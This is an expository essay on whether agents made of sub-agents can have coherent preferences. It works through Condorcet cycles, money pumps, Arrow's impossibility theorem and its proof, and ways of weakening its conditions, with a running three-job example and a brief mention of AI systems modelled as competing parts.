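# Can an agent made of sub-agents have preferences? Social choice theory applied to composite agents

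## What does it mean for an agent made of parts to have preferences?

A composite agent is an agent whose behaviour results from the interaction of two or more smaller agents, called sub-agents or parts, each with its own preferences over the options the composite faces. Examples include a household in which two adults must agree on one town but want different ones, and an appointments committee whose members back different candidates. A single person may also be a composite agent if she wants both to finish her work tonight and to go to bed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a long tradition, including Plato and Bishop Butler, of likening conflict within one person to conflict among the citizens of a state.

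A group of AI systems that share a task but pursue different goals is a fourth example. Some researchers also describe a single system as a group of parts with different goals. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) models both humans and language models as compositions of competing drives. Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* describes a hypothetical AI in which one part tracks helpfulness to the user and another tracks harmlessness.

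People often say that a household wants a garden or that a committee prefers the second candidate, but it is less clear what would make such a sentence true when the members disagree. Most of the tools for answering this question come from decision theory, which studies how an agent's preferences should cohere, and social choice theory, which studies how many individuals' preferences can be combined into one.

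### Three jobs and no best one

An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent considers one at least as good as the other. They are transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C. A ranking with both properties is an ordering, and it may contain ties.

An agent's preferences can fail to be complete or transitive. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), someone may have no view about whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty. This is different from finding the two outcomes equally good. Transitivity can fail when differences are small. Suppose there are a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker who tastes no difference between neighbouring cups finds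 each as good as the next, but may still firmly prefer the first cup to the thousandth.

Suppose a woman has three job offers and cares about comfort, money and standing. We can treat each concern as a part of her with its own ordering of the jobs. Job A is a cataloguing post at a well-known museum, with short hours and poor pay. Job B, in an insurance office, has the best pay and bearable hours but no prestige. Job C is a junior post in a ministry, with gruelling work, high prestige and pay between that of the other two.

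| Part | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | A | B | C |
| Money | B | C | A |
| Standing | C | A | B |

A list like this, which gives the preferences of every part, is called a profile. An aggregation rule is a function that takes a profile and returns a preference for the whole. The obvious one is majority voting over pairs of options. Comfort and standing both put A above B, so the whole prefers A to B. Comfort and money both put B above C, so the whole prefers B to C. If the whole had an ordering, it would have to prefer A to C. But money and standing both put C above A, so the whole prefers C to A, and majority voting doesn't give it an ordering.

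The result is a cycle. Each part has a best job, but the woman as a whole has none, because whichever job she picks, two of her three parts prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet published this paradox of voting in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets it out with the same three rankings, held by three voters. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty extends far beyond majority voting.

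### What a cycle costs

The best-known objection to cyclic preferences is that someone who has them can be led to lose money. Suppose the woman holds offer A, and a recruiter charges $20 to exchange any offer for another. She pays to swap A for C, which money and standing favour, then C for B, which money and comfort favour, and then B for A, which comfort and standing favour. She is back with A and $60 poorer, though two of her three parts favoured each trade and nothing is wrong with any part's own ordering. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives a nearly identical example, in which salary and prestige conflict and a dean sells an academic three contracts in turn.

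Arguments of this kind are called money pumps. They assume that the exploiter can attach a good, such as money, to every option, and that at each step the agent finds some fee, however small, worth paying for the swap it prefers. Mongin (2012) notes in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that critics have challenged both the step from a cycle to exploitation and the step from exploitation to irrationality.

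The most obvious way to avoid the money pump is foresight. In a simplified pump, only the last trade, from B back to A, carries a fee. A woman who knows the whole sequence can reason backwards from its end. If she takes B, she will pay to return to A, so the second offer is a choice between C and A less the fee, and she keeps C and pays nothing.

Gustafsson concedes this and changes the order of the offers. In the revised pump, the woman holds A, and the recruiter first offers to let her pay a fee to keep A for good. If she refuses, she may take B for good instead. If she refuses again, she chooses freely between A and C. Reasoning backwards, she sees that she would take C at the last step. The middle step is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. The first step is then a choice between B and A less the fee, and she pays. Yet she could have kept A for nothing by refusing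 every offer. Foresight does not help her, and it would not help the three parts if they voted at each step on the outcomes they foresaw, because the same majorities would win at every step.

However, Mongin points out that the classic money pump works only against cycles of strict preference, not against other failures of transitivity such as the coffee drinker's. There is also a simpler objection to cyclic preferences in a composite, which doesn't depend on a recruiter. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, those preferences don't help them choose among the three. This objection doesn't show that preferences must be fully transitive either, since intransitive preferences can still single out an option, but it does count against the woman's cycle.

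### Ranks and strengths

Majority voting ignores how much each part cares. The part that cares about comfort may barely distinguish A from B, while the part that cares about money finds A close to unbearable. Giving the stronger preference more weight might break the cycle, but that requires a measure of how strong each part's preferences are, which orderings don't provide.

A utility function assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for preferred ones. In the weakest case, the numbers show only rank, so Comfort's ordering of A, B and C could be numbered 3, 2 and 1 or 100, 2 and 1. Averages of such numbers are meaningless, because renumbering the options can change which average is higher without changing the ranking. An even chance of options numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while an even chance of options numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Changing the top option's number from 5 to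 10 keeps the ranking the same but raises the second average to 5, above the first.

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, gave the gaps between the numbers a meaning by asking about lotteries. Suppose a gamble gives comfort its best job, A, with some probability and its worst, C, otherwise. We can vary that probability until comfort finds the gamble exactly as good as getting job B for certain. If that happens at three quarters, B lies three quarters of the way up from C to A. With C at 0 and A at 1, B gets 0.75. With C at 1 and A at 5, B gets 4. The relative sizes of the gaps are the same on both scales, although the zero point and the unit are arbitrary.

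This procedure assumes that the part values a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. An agent that ranks uncertain options this way, using a single utility function, is an expected-utility maximiser. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries can take this form if and only if they are an ordering and satisfy two further conditions, continuity and lottery independence. Continuity requires that, for any three options, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Lottery independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, leaves their ranking unchanged. For example, if the woman prefers A to B, she must also prefer a coin toss between A and C to one between B and C.

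Many people violate lottery independence, even though it seems harmless. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the standard example in the early 1950s. In one version, a ticket is drawn from a hundred. The safe option pays $2,400 whichever ticket is drawn, while the risky one pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. Many people choose the safe option. But when those 66 tickets pay nothing under either option, many of the same people prefer the risky one. This switch violates lottery independence, because in each case the 66 tickets pay the same under both options. Decision theorists still disagree about whether the switch is a mistake.

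Even if a part meets every condition, its utility scale applies only to that part. Two people can rank all options and lotteries identically even if one thinks the options range from torment to a dream come true and the other thinks they are all rather bad, so you can't tell the difference from their preferences. Likewise, putting comfort and money each on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't establish that a tenth of a point matters equally on both. Measuring one part's gain against another's requires a further assumption, called comparability between parts. A weighted sum of the parts' utilities must set an exchange rate between their scales, usually through the weights.

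### What "defined" could mean

Whether the woman has a preference among the three jobs depends on what it means for a composite to have preferences. It could mean that a rule derives them from the parts, that the composite's choices reveal them, or that the parts would agree on them and keep to the agreement.

Many rules are available for combining the parts' rankings, and they can give different results for the same parts. On the profile in the table, majority voting produces a cycle. A rule that ranks one job above another only when all three parts do so ranks no pair, since the parts are never unanimous. Giving two points for a first place and one for a second leaves every job tied on three points, which is a valid ordering but an unhelpful one. Letting standing decide gives C, then A, then B. List (2014) makes the general point in *Three kinds of collective attitudes* that an attitude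 summarising the members' attitudes exists only relative to a rule. Such a summary need not guide anyone's action. For example, a pollster can work out what most people born in a given year prefer, even if those people have only their birth year in common.

The philosopher Robert Nozick held that a person's reasons do not come with weights attached, and that the person assigns the weights by deciding. If he was right, there may have been no rule for the woman's decision to follow before she made it.

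Alternatively, preference can be defined by choice, as the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938. An agent then counts as holding X at least as good as Y if it picks X from some set that also contains Y. Under this definition the woman's preferences are complete, since she has to take something, but they may not be consistent. The usual test of consistency is that an agent that chooses X when Y is available must never choose Y and reject X from another set containing both.

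Suppose the woman decides by majority vote among her parts, always comparing A with B first and then the winner with C. Offered all three jobs, she takes C, because A beats B and then C beats A. If the museum withdraws its offer of A, she takes B over C. She has chosen each of B and C when the other was available, so her choices reveal no ordering. Suppose instead that the part that cares about money always decides. Then she chooses like someone who ranks the jobs B, C, A, and an observer couldn't tell from her choices that her parts disagreed.

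Observers can also infer a composite agent's attitudes from its behaviour, without polling its parts. If a bet that pays $1 if a candidate wins trades at 60 cents in an election market, observers read the price as the market's 60 per cent confidence that the candidate will win. List points out that this figure may differ from the result of a poll of the same people, because well-informed traders have more reason to take part and traders bet partly on what other traders believe.

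Philosophers disagree about whether a pattern in behaviour counts as a preference. Some hold that preferences are states of mind, in which case a committee or a machine can at most behave as if it had them. List takes a more permissive view, on which an organisation's desires are whichever of its states guide its actions towards a goal. On that view, a committee may literally want things, provided that its behaviour is coherent enough that describing it as wanting things explains something.

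An agreement among the parts requires more than a coherent record of choices. *Five elements of group agency* (2023) lists the capacity to make and honour commitments as one mark of group agency, and requires that members go along with the arrangement intentionally, if not always voluntarily. The three jobs show why honouring a commitment is the hard part. Suppose the parts settle on A. Money and standing would both gain by moving to C. From C, comfort and money would both gain by moving to B, and from B, comfort and standing would both gain by returning to A. Whichever job the parts choose, some pair would abandon it if that pair could act alone. An agreement on A can still last if reopening it is difficult or requires everyone's consent, much as a lease can keep a household in one town after two of its three members want to leave.

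The same woman can therefore have no ordering under majority rule, choose as if she ranked B first, C second and A third, and have a standing agreement on A that two of her parts regret. These findings are compatible, but they call for different evidence. Theorems about aggregation limit what any rule can deliver, while observed behaviour can show whether a composite chooses as if it had an ordering. Whether an agreement lasts depends on what each part could get by breaking it.

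## Can the parts' rankings always be combined into one ranking?

Majority voting gave the woman with three job offers a cycle instead of a ranking. From Condorcet onwards, people looked for better rules mostly by proposing particular ones and studying how they behaved. Arrow instead listed properties that a good rule ought to have and asked which rules have all of them. He proved that no rule does if there are at least three options and finitely many parts.

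### The five conditions

Arrow's theorem concerns five conditions on an aggregation rule:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every profile, whatever orderings the parts have.
- Ordering: the result is always an ordering, never a cycle or a ranking with gaps.
- The Pareto condition: if every part prefers X to Y, the whole prefers X to Y.
- Arrow's independence: the whole's ranking of X and Y depends only on how the parts rank X and Y.
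- No dictator: there is no part whose strict preferences always become the preferences of the whole.

Unrestricted domain is a demanding condition because the rule must return an ordering for every possible profile, meaning every combination of rankings the parts could have. Three options have 13 possible orderings when ties are allowed, so three parts can produce 2,197 profiles. The condition makes sense when, for example, someone has to design a committee before knowing what its members will want.

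Arrow's later argument for the ordering condition was that a choice shouldn't depend on the path taken to it. Suppose the woman sorts her offers into two overlapping shortlists, lets her parts vote within each, and then has them vote between the winners. If the shortlists are A with B and B with C, the winners are A and B, and A wins the final vote. If they are A with C and B with C, the winners are C and B, and B wins the final vote, even though nothing about the jobs or her parts has changed.

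Arrow thought the Pareto condition "not debatable except perhaps on a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want". Independence is harder to grasp because it compares different profiles. If comfort's ranking changed only by B moving from the middle to the top or bottom, the whole's ranking of A and C would have to stay the same.

A dictator in Arrow's sense is a part whose strict preferences the group always shares, even if that part has no control over the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a three-member committee that votes by majority, where one member always adopts the preferences of whoever sits nearest. He counts as a dictator because he and the person he copies always form a majority. This example depends on a restricted set of profiles. When every profile is possible, a dictator must also prevail when all the other parts disagree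 with it, which is much closer to the ordinary meaning.

Each rule tried on the three jobs breaks one of these conditions. Majority voting can produce a cycle. Ranking one job above another only when all three parts agree leaves some pairs unranked. Awarding points by rank violates independence, and letting standing decide makes it a dictator.

### Why there must be a dictator

The proof tracks which groups of parts are decisive. A group is decisive if, whenever all its members prefer one option to another, the whole does too, whatever the remaining parts prefer. Eastaugh (2023), in *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics*, credits this idea to Arrow. The Pareto condition makes the group of all parts decisive, and a dictator is a decisive group with one member. The proof gets from the full group to a single part in two steps, which *The connection between Arrow theorem and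 Sperner lemma* (2022) calls field expansion and group contraction.

Field expansion starts by assuming that the whole prefers A to B whenever every part in a certain group prefers A to B and every other part prefers B to A. Suppose there is a third option, C, and that every member of the group ranks A first, then B, then C, while every other part ranks B first and A and C in either order. The whole prefers A to B by assumption, and B to C because every part does. By transitivity, it prefers A to C.

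The parts outside the group could have ranked A and C either way. Since the whole's ranking of A and C can't depend on where anyone places B, the whole must prefer A to C whenever the group does. A similar profile, in which the group's members rank C, A, B and everyone else puts A last, shows that the whole must also prefer C to B whenever the group does. Repeating these two steps extends the result to every pair of options, so a group is decisive if the whole adopts its ranking of even one pair when everyone else ranks that pair the opposite way.

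For group contraction, the three jobs supply exactly the profile the proof needs. Comfort ranks them A, B, C; money ranks them B, C, A; and standing ranks them C, A, B. Suppose that comfort and money together are decisive. Both prefer B to C, so the whole prefers B to C. What about A and C? Since the whole's ranking is complete, there are two possibilities:

1. The whole prefers A to C. Comfort is the only part that does, so comfort has won a contest against all the others and is decisive alone.
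2. The whole finds C at least as good as A. Since it prefers B to C, it must also prefer B to A. Money is the only part that prefers B to A, so money is decisive alone.

The same reasoning works for a decisive group of any size. If we split the group in two and give one half comfort's ranking, the other half money's, and all parts outside the group standing's, we can show that one of the halves must be decisive. The argument still works when no parts are outside the group, so we can start with all the parts together. If the number of parts is finite, repeatedly splitting the decisive group eventually leaves one part, which is a dictator.

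Majority voting produces a consistent ordering for many profiles. Arrow proved only that no rule without a dictator can meet the other four conditions on every profile.

With infinitely many parts, the splitting may never end. Peter Fishburn showed that a rule can then meet all five conditions, and Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann explained why. Under the first four conditions, the decisive groups form an ultrafilter. This means that the members shared by any two decisive groups also form a decisive group, and that if the parts are divided into two groups, exactly one of the two is decisive. With finitely many parts, one part is always decisive by itself, but with infinitely many, there may be no such part.

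If there is no dictator, every group that leaves out only finitely many parts is decisive, so the rest can overrule any finite number of dissenters. Also, no one could use a non-dictatorial rule in general. Eastaugh constructs a society with countably many members in which any such rule would yield a solution to the halting problem, the task of deciding whether an arbitrary computer program ever stops, which no program can do.

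### Weakening transitivity

Finite composites must give up one of the conditions, and transitivity is a natural candidate. The coffee drinker who can't taste one more grain of sugar has transitive strict preferences but intransitive indifference, and we don't usually think anything is wrong with him. The economist Charles Plott also showed that Arrow's argument about paths supports only the transitivity of strict preference. If ties need not be transitive, the contraction step fails, because "B is better than C" and "C is as good as A" no longer imply that B is better than A.

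A different argument still works. Suppose comfort and money are decisive together, and so are money and standing. In the three-job profile, comfort and money rank B above C, while money and standing rank C above A. The whole therefore ranks B above C and C above A, and so B above A. Money is the only part that ranks B above A, so money is decisive alone. In general, the members common to any two decisive groups also form a decisive group, so there is a smallest decisive group, contained in all the others.

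Gibbard (2014), in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, called this arrangement a liberum veto oligarchy, after the right of any member of the old Polish parliament to block its business. The whole agrees with the oligarchs when they agree with each other and is indifferent when they don't. Each oligarch must have a veto because, if the whole ever overruled one of them, the remaining parts would be decisive without it, and the oligarchs would not be the smallest decisive group.

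This is a serious drawback, because any disagreement among oligarchs ends in a tie. If all three of the woman's parts are oligarchs, she is indifferent among the three jobs. If only comfort and money are oligarchs, she prefers B to C but finds A exactly as good as either, and standing has no influence on the result. A composite with many parts has the same problem, because one oligarch can block a preference that all the other parts share.

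An even weaker requirement is that strict preferences never form a cycle. This would allow A to be better than B, and B better than C, while A and C are tied. Blau and Deb (1977), in *Social Decision Functions and the Veto*, explain that this condition is appealing because it avoids the voting paradox and, when there are finitely many options, lets the composite agent choose from any set of them.

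When the parts outnumber the options, this way out can work without giving any single part a veto. Suppose that seven parts each rank three options, and that the whole prefers one option to another if at least five parts do, and otherwise treats the two as tied. A cycle would need at least five supporters at each of its three steps, so at most two parts could withhold support at each step, or six in all. But no part's ranking can support every step of a cycle, so all seven parts would have to withhold support somewhere. Cycles are therefore impossible, and no part has a veto because any five of the others can decide.

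Cycles become possible again as options are added. With seven parts and seven options, a cycle can occur even if ranking one option above another requires the support of six parts, because a different part can dissent at each of the seven steps. Only requiring unanimity prevents cycles, and that gives every part a veto. Blair and Pollak (1982) proved more generally that when there are more options than parts, any rule that avoids cycles and meets Arrow's domain, Pareto and independence conditions gives some part a veto over at least a critical number of pairs of options. As the number of options grows without limit, the share of pairs that some part can veto approaches one.

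Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein had found a veto in 1972 by adding a condition called positive responsiveness, under which a tie breaks in favour of an option as soon as one part moves towards it. As Ferejohn and Grether state the result in *Some new impossibility theorems* (1977), there must then be some part such that, whenever it prefers X to Y, the whole finds X at least as good as Y. The result doesn't apply to the five-of-seven rule, because a tie at three against four remains a tie when one part switches sides. However, that rule does allow any three parts to block a change together. *Acyclic choice and group veto* (1985) uses such group vetoes to prove impossibility results that don't require more options than parts.

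Dropping transitivity can therefore help a lot when a large electorate chooses among a few options, but it can't help much when a person with three concerns chooses among a dozen job offers.

### Leaving some options unranked

Dropping completeness, the requirement that the whole rank every pair of options, still leads to an oligarchy when the parts have orderings, because the argument about overlapping groups doesn't depend on completeness. The only difference is that when the oligarchs disagree about two options, the whole leaves them unranked instead of tied. Ranking options only where all the parts agree, for example, meets every condition except completeness.

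Would it help if the parts could leave options unranked too? Rossi, Venable and Walsh, in *Aggregating preferences cannot be fair*, consider a hundred agents, of whom 99 prefer A to B. Calling A and B incomparable because of one dissenter seems excessive, and a more sophisticated rule might rank A above B and compensate the dissenter on another pair.

Rossi and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, any rule for combining the agents' rankings gives one agent the power of a "weak dictator". If this agent prefers A to B, the whole never prefers B to A. A weak dictator has less power than Arrow's dictator, because the whole may leave A and B unranked. The result applies when there are at least two agents and at least three options, each agent's ranking has a single best and a single worst option, and the combined ranking has one or the other. The rule must also satisfy independence,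 be able to produce any result, and never lower an option in the combined ranking because an agent raised it in its own.

The requirement of a single best or worst option is a real restriction, and Rossi and colleagues hoped that looser rankings would permit a fairer rule. There is little room for such a rule if the parts' rankings may also be complete, since some part will have a veto whenever all the rankings are complete. *Aggregating Partially Ordered Preferences* (Pini, Rossi and colleagues, 2009), a longer treatment, likewise finds that allowing incomparable options doesn't remove the classical impossibility results.

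### Restricting what the parts can want

So far the parts could rank the options in any order. Suppose instead that the woman is choosing only whether to work 20, 35 or 50 hours a week. Comfort prefers fewer hours and money prefers more. Standing likes 35 best, then 50, then 20, which it regards as unserious. Majority voting ranks 35 first, 50 second and 20 last, with no cycle.

Preferences like these are single-peaked. The options lie along a line, each part has a favourite point on it, and each part likes options less the further they are from that point in either direction. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if the profile is single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, majority voting always gives an ordering. The median part's favourite, here standing, ranks first. A majority of parts have favourites at or above it and prefer it to any option with fewer hours, and a majority have favourites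 at or below it and prefer it to any option with more hours.

With an even number of parts, ties can make the combined ranking intransitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two voters with the rankings C, A, B and B, C, A, which are single-peaked along the line B, C, A. A ties with B and B ties with C, but both voters prefer C to A. One fix, from Hervé Moulin, is to add a "phantom" voter whose single-peaked ranking never changes. In a household of two adults, the phantom could be a standing default that settles their disagreements.

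This way out requires somebody to know in advance that the parts' preferences will fit one line. In the three-job example, they don't fit any line. A part with strict single-peaked preferences over three options never ranks the middle one last, but each job is ranked last by some part: A by the money part, B by the standing part and C by the comfort part. The jobs differ in hours, pay and prestige all at once, and the parts care about different ones.

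The parts' rankings may be easier to combine if the parts can talk to each other. Some political theorists have argued that deliberation brings people to see a question in terms of the same underlying issue, even if they still disagree about the answer. List and colleagues published evidence in 2013 that deliberation sometimes moves preferences towards single-peakedness.

### Dropping independence

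The Borda count is the points system already tried on the three jobs, with two points for a first place and one for a second. It always produces an ordering, meets the Pareto condition and has no dictator. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) lists the Eurovision Song Contest and Formula 1 among the competitions that use similar points systems.

*Arrovian Independence and the Aggregation of Choice Functions* (Kretz and Puppe, 2025) gives an example of this drawback, in which a committee of seven considers three candidates.

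| Number of members | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | X | Y | Z |
| 2 | Z | X | Y |
| 3 | Y | Z | X |

If only X and Y apply, X wins because four members prefer X and three prefer Y. If Z also applies, Y gets eight points, Z gets seven and X gets six. Z doesn't win, but Z's application has moved Y above X even though no member has changed their mind.

The committee could avoid this reversal by counting points once, over everyone who might apply, and keeping the result. Y would then rank above X whether or not Z applied. But suppose the three members who rank the candidates Y, Z, X come to think less of Z and switch to Y, X, Z. X now overtakes Y, by nine points to eight, although every member still ranks X against Y as before. Kretz and Puppe point out that Arrow's own discussion confused the two ways of counting. Counting afresh each time satisfies independence as Arrow first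 wrote it, because the choice from a given list depends only on how members rank the people on that list, but it doesn't produce a stable ranking. Counting once produces a stable ranking but violates independence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that little has been written in defence of independence. It also reports Gerry Mackie's objection that, in the American presidential election of 2000, independence would forbid using voters' opinions of Ralph Nader to compare Al Gore with George W. Bush, although Nader was on the ballot. The objection has some merit. The three members who favour Y rank Z second and X last, while the four who favour X rank Y second. The Borda count in effect treats the wider gap between X and Y in the first group's rankings as a stronger preference.

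But it is a poor measure of strength, because Z may sit between Y and X for reasons unrelated to how much anyone minds X. Whoever draws up the list of candidates can also affect who wins, and members may gain by misreporting their rankings. The Borda count can even reject an option that beats every other one head to head. In a stylised American election in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, Gore beats each of his three rivals in pairwise votes, but Bush wins on points. Still, for a composite with a fixed list of options, dropping independence is a smaller loss than accepting an oligarchy. The Borda count doesn't help the woman, though, because her three jobs tie on points.

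### Choosing without a ranking

The committee that recounts for each list of options has no fixed ranking, but it can always choose. In *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, Gibbard (2014) traced Arrow's result chiefly to the combination of independence with what he called fixity, the requirement that a single preference relation determines every choice, whatever options are available. This raises the question of what becomes possible if the whole only has to choose.

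Fixity amounts to two conditions on choices. Contraction consistency requires that an option chosen from a set is also chosen from any smaller set that contains it. The committee violates this condition because it chooses Y from all three candidates but X once Z withdraws. Expansion consistency requires that an option chosen from each of two sets is also chosen from the two combined. *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) cites Amartya Sen's proof that, when there are finitely many options, choices can come from a preference relation if and only if they meet both conditions.

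Kretz and Puppe let the parts supply choices instead of rankings and require the parts and the whole to meet the same consistency conditions. They use a stronger form of independence: whether the whole may choose X from a set depends only on which parts would choose X from that set. They also assume that extra support never hurts an option and that the whole copies its parts when they all choose alike. If choices must meet both consistency conditions, only dictatorship is possible. This is mainly because of expansion consistency, which, with four or more options, is enough on its own to give one part control over every choice except the one from the full set.

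Oligarchies become possible if contraction consistency stays and expansion consistency is replaced by the milder condition that removing options the whole would not have chosen never brings new ones into its choice. The whole may then choose anything that at least one oligarch would choose. If no consistency between sets is required, a rule can also treat all parts alike and accept any option that enough of them would choose. The quota must be low enough that some option always reaches it. Seven parts choosing among three options may split three, two and two, so the quota can't be higher than three. For three parts and three jobs it can't be higher than one, so the woman may take any job that at least one of her parts would choose, which includes all three jobs.

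## Does Arrow's theorem apply inside a single agent?

The proof of Arrow's theorem uses only orderings and a rule for combining them, so it applies to one person's rankings of options by comfort, money and standing as well as to the rankings of three voters. However, Arrow chose his conditions with societies in mind, and the usual reasons for accepting them are that voters may want anything and that none of them should rule the rest. It is less clear why the same conditions should apply to one person's motives.

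### A person as a committee

Goethe's Faust complains that two souls live in his breast. Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause took up the idea in "Goethe's Faust, Arrow's Possibility Theorem and the Individual Decision-Taker" (1986), which treats a person's viewpoints as voters and classifies the characters that result. Vienneau (2010) explains in *Faustian Agents* that Krause uses "character" for a person's method of choosing when several rankings conflict, so two people could share every viewpoint and still differ in character.

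Arrow's theorem limits the characters a person can have. Unless one viewpoint always prevails, a character must break one of the other conditions, for example by producing preference cycles. The mathematician Kenneth May had similarly used Arrow's framework in 1954 to explain cycles in people's choices.

Earlier work of this kind gave every viewpoint a complete ranking, but real motives often leave some pairs of options unranked. Joseph Raz argued that, for many people, ranking their children against sums of money would be inconsistent with being a parent. *Plural identities and preference formation* (Binder 2014) allows each part to have an incomplete ranking. Instead of the Pareto condition, Binder requires only that, for every pair of options, there is at least one part whose preference the whole adopts when no other part has a view. In place of Arrow's independence, Binder requires that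 the whole keep its preference for X over Y if no part withdraws its support for X and no part that had no view comes to prefer Y.

With at least two parts and three options, these conditions again give control to a single part if the whole's preferences must be transitive. That part has more control than an Arrow dictator, under which the other parts can still settle ties. In Binder's theorem, if the controlling part doesn't rank two options, the whole doesn't either, even if every other part prefers the same one.

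Binder also considers a more equal arrangement, in which the whole adopts a part's preference between two options whenever no other part has one. With four or more options, any rule that does this will produce a cycle for some combinations of the parts' preferences, even when no two parts disagree. Suppose a woman is choosing between teaching and research, in Turin or in Leeds. One part of her cares about colleagues and compares only posts in the same line of work, preferring the teachers in Turin and the researchers in Leeds. Another part cares about pay and, because living costs differ, compares only posts in the same city. Teaching pays better in Leeds and research pays better in Turin. If she adopts both parts' preferences, she prefers teaching in Turin to teaching in Leeds, teaching in Leeds to research in Leeds, research in Leeds to research in Turin, and research in Turin to teaching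 in Turin.

A person choosing among four posts can have cyclic preferences even if her parts don't disagree about any pair of them. She might prefer teaching in Turin to teaching in Leeds for the colleagues, teaching in Leeds to research in Leeds for the pay, research in Leeds to research in Turin for the colleagues, and research in Turin to teaching in Turin for the pay.

Binder's solution is to allow only profiles in which, whenever some part prefers X to Y and some part prefers Y to Z, some part also prefers X to Z. The woman's parts don't meet this condition because neither compares teaching in Turin with research in Leeds. For profiles that do, this rule always gives transitive preferences: the whole prefers X to Y when at least one part does and no part prefers Y to X. No single part determines the whole's preferences, but every part has a veto. The three-job profile meets the condition,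 but there the rule in effect requires unanimity and ranks none of the jobs.

### Only one profile

The woman with three job offers has one set of concerns, and each concern ranks the jobs in one way. Unrestricted domain and Arrow's independence both concern what would happen if those rankings were different, so they seem to place no constraint on her. Without them, she can rank the jobs however she likes. For example, she can rank A first, then C, then B, which overrides no unanimous preference and doesn't follow any one concern.

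Robert Parks, and independently Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, proved impossibility theorems in 1976 that hold even for a single profile. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, these theorems replace independence with a condition called neutrality. Neutrality requires that if the parts divide over X and Y exactly as they divide over Z and W, the whole must rank the two pairs the same way.

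The three-job profile shows how such a proof can work. If comfort and money together outweigh standing, the contraction step in Arrow's proof shows that either comfort alone or money alone must also beat the other two parts over some pair of jobs. By neutrality, that part beats the other two over every pair that divides them in the same way. This proof moves to another pair of options at the point where Arrow's moves to another profile.

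The theorems therefore need more options, varied enough that many patterns of disagreement can occur. With only the three jobs, the woman could satisfy neutrality by treating them all as equally good.

Neutrality is also much harder to accept than independence. Suppose job A saves the woman ten hours a week compared with job B but pays $100 a year less, while job C saves her ten minutes a week compared with job D but pays $50,000 a year less. If all four jobs are equally prestigious, her parts divide in the same way over both pairs. Neutrality then forbids her to choose A over B while choosing D over C. The economist Paul Samuelson ridiculed the condition with an example about redistributing chocolate. Neutrality makes more sense for a composite that has only rankings to use, such as a panel whose chair receives the members' ranked lists with the applicants' names and records removed.

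So neutrality doesn't make the theorem apply to most people. Still, there are reasons to consider more than one profile. Serge Kolm suggested that whether we can justify using a rule depends partly on what it would have done with other preferences. If the woman would have ranked the museum first whatever her concerns had been, it is hard to say that she ranked it first because of them. Binder adds that we may want a method that works for different people.

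Ian Little had resisted this line of thought in 1952. He argued that if tastes change, we may expect a new ordering but needn't expect it to bear any particular relation to the old one. On Little's view, the woman could go through many profiles in her life without having to meet any condition, such as Arrow's independence, that links her rankings under different profiles.

### Reasons that can't be reshuffled

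Susan Hurley's *Supervenience and the possibility of coherence* (1985) goes further and denies that the other profiles are possible. Values supervene on facts, so two options can't differ in how kind, fair or comfortable they are unless they also differ in some factual respect. Unlike a voter's preferences, a ranking by comfort can't change unless the options do. Job A is more comfortable than job B because its hours are shorter, and if B had the shorter hours, it would be a different job. A rule for combining the woman's values therefore doesn't need to cover profiles in which B ranks above A in comfort. Hurley objected similarly to the single-profile theorems, because neutrality ignores the facts on which the options' value depends.

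Philosophers of science have debated almost the same point. Thomas Kuhn held that scientists choose between theories by their accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He thought no neutral algorithm could combine these criteria, because scientists can reasonably weight them differently and so many algorithms are acceptable. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, treats the criteria as voters and argues that no algorithm is acceptable if Arrow's conditions are reasonable here. Okasha considers restricting the domain, which would make sense if, for example, every gain in simplicity reduced accuracy, but doubts that such trade-offs always hold.

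Morreau (2015), in a paper also called *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, objected that this argument doesn't apply to the choice between Copernican and Ptolemaic astronomy, an example Kuhn discussed at length. Which theory is simpler depends on what the theories are, so simplicity could not have ranked them the other way. Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, was inclined to agree about simplicity. Accuracy rankings can vary, however, because the same theory can fit one set of data well and another badly. Okasha therefore thought it an open mathematical question whether Arrow's result holds when one ranking is fixed and the others can vary.

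*The limitations of the Arrovian consistency of domains with a fixed preference* (Nguyen, 2019) points out that a 2006 theorem by Sakai and Shimoji already showed that Arrow's other conditions are compatible when one part's ranking is fixed. Suppose comfort always ranks the jobs A, B, C, while money and standing can rank them in any way. The whole can put A first and let money decide between B and C. Comfort isn't a dictator, because money can put C above B, and money isn't one, because it can't put B above A. The Pareto condition holds because the parts never all prefer another job to A.

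Standing has no influence under this rule, but it could with five jobs. Comfort's favourite would come first, money would order comfort's second and third choices, and standing would order the last two.

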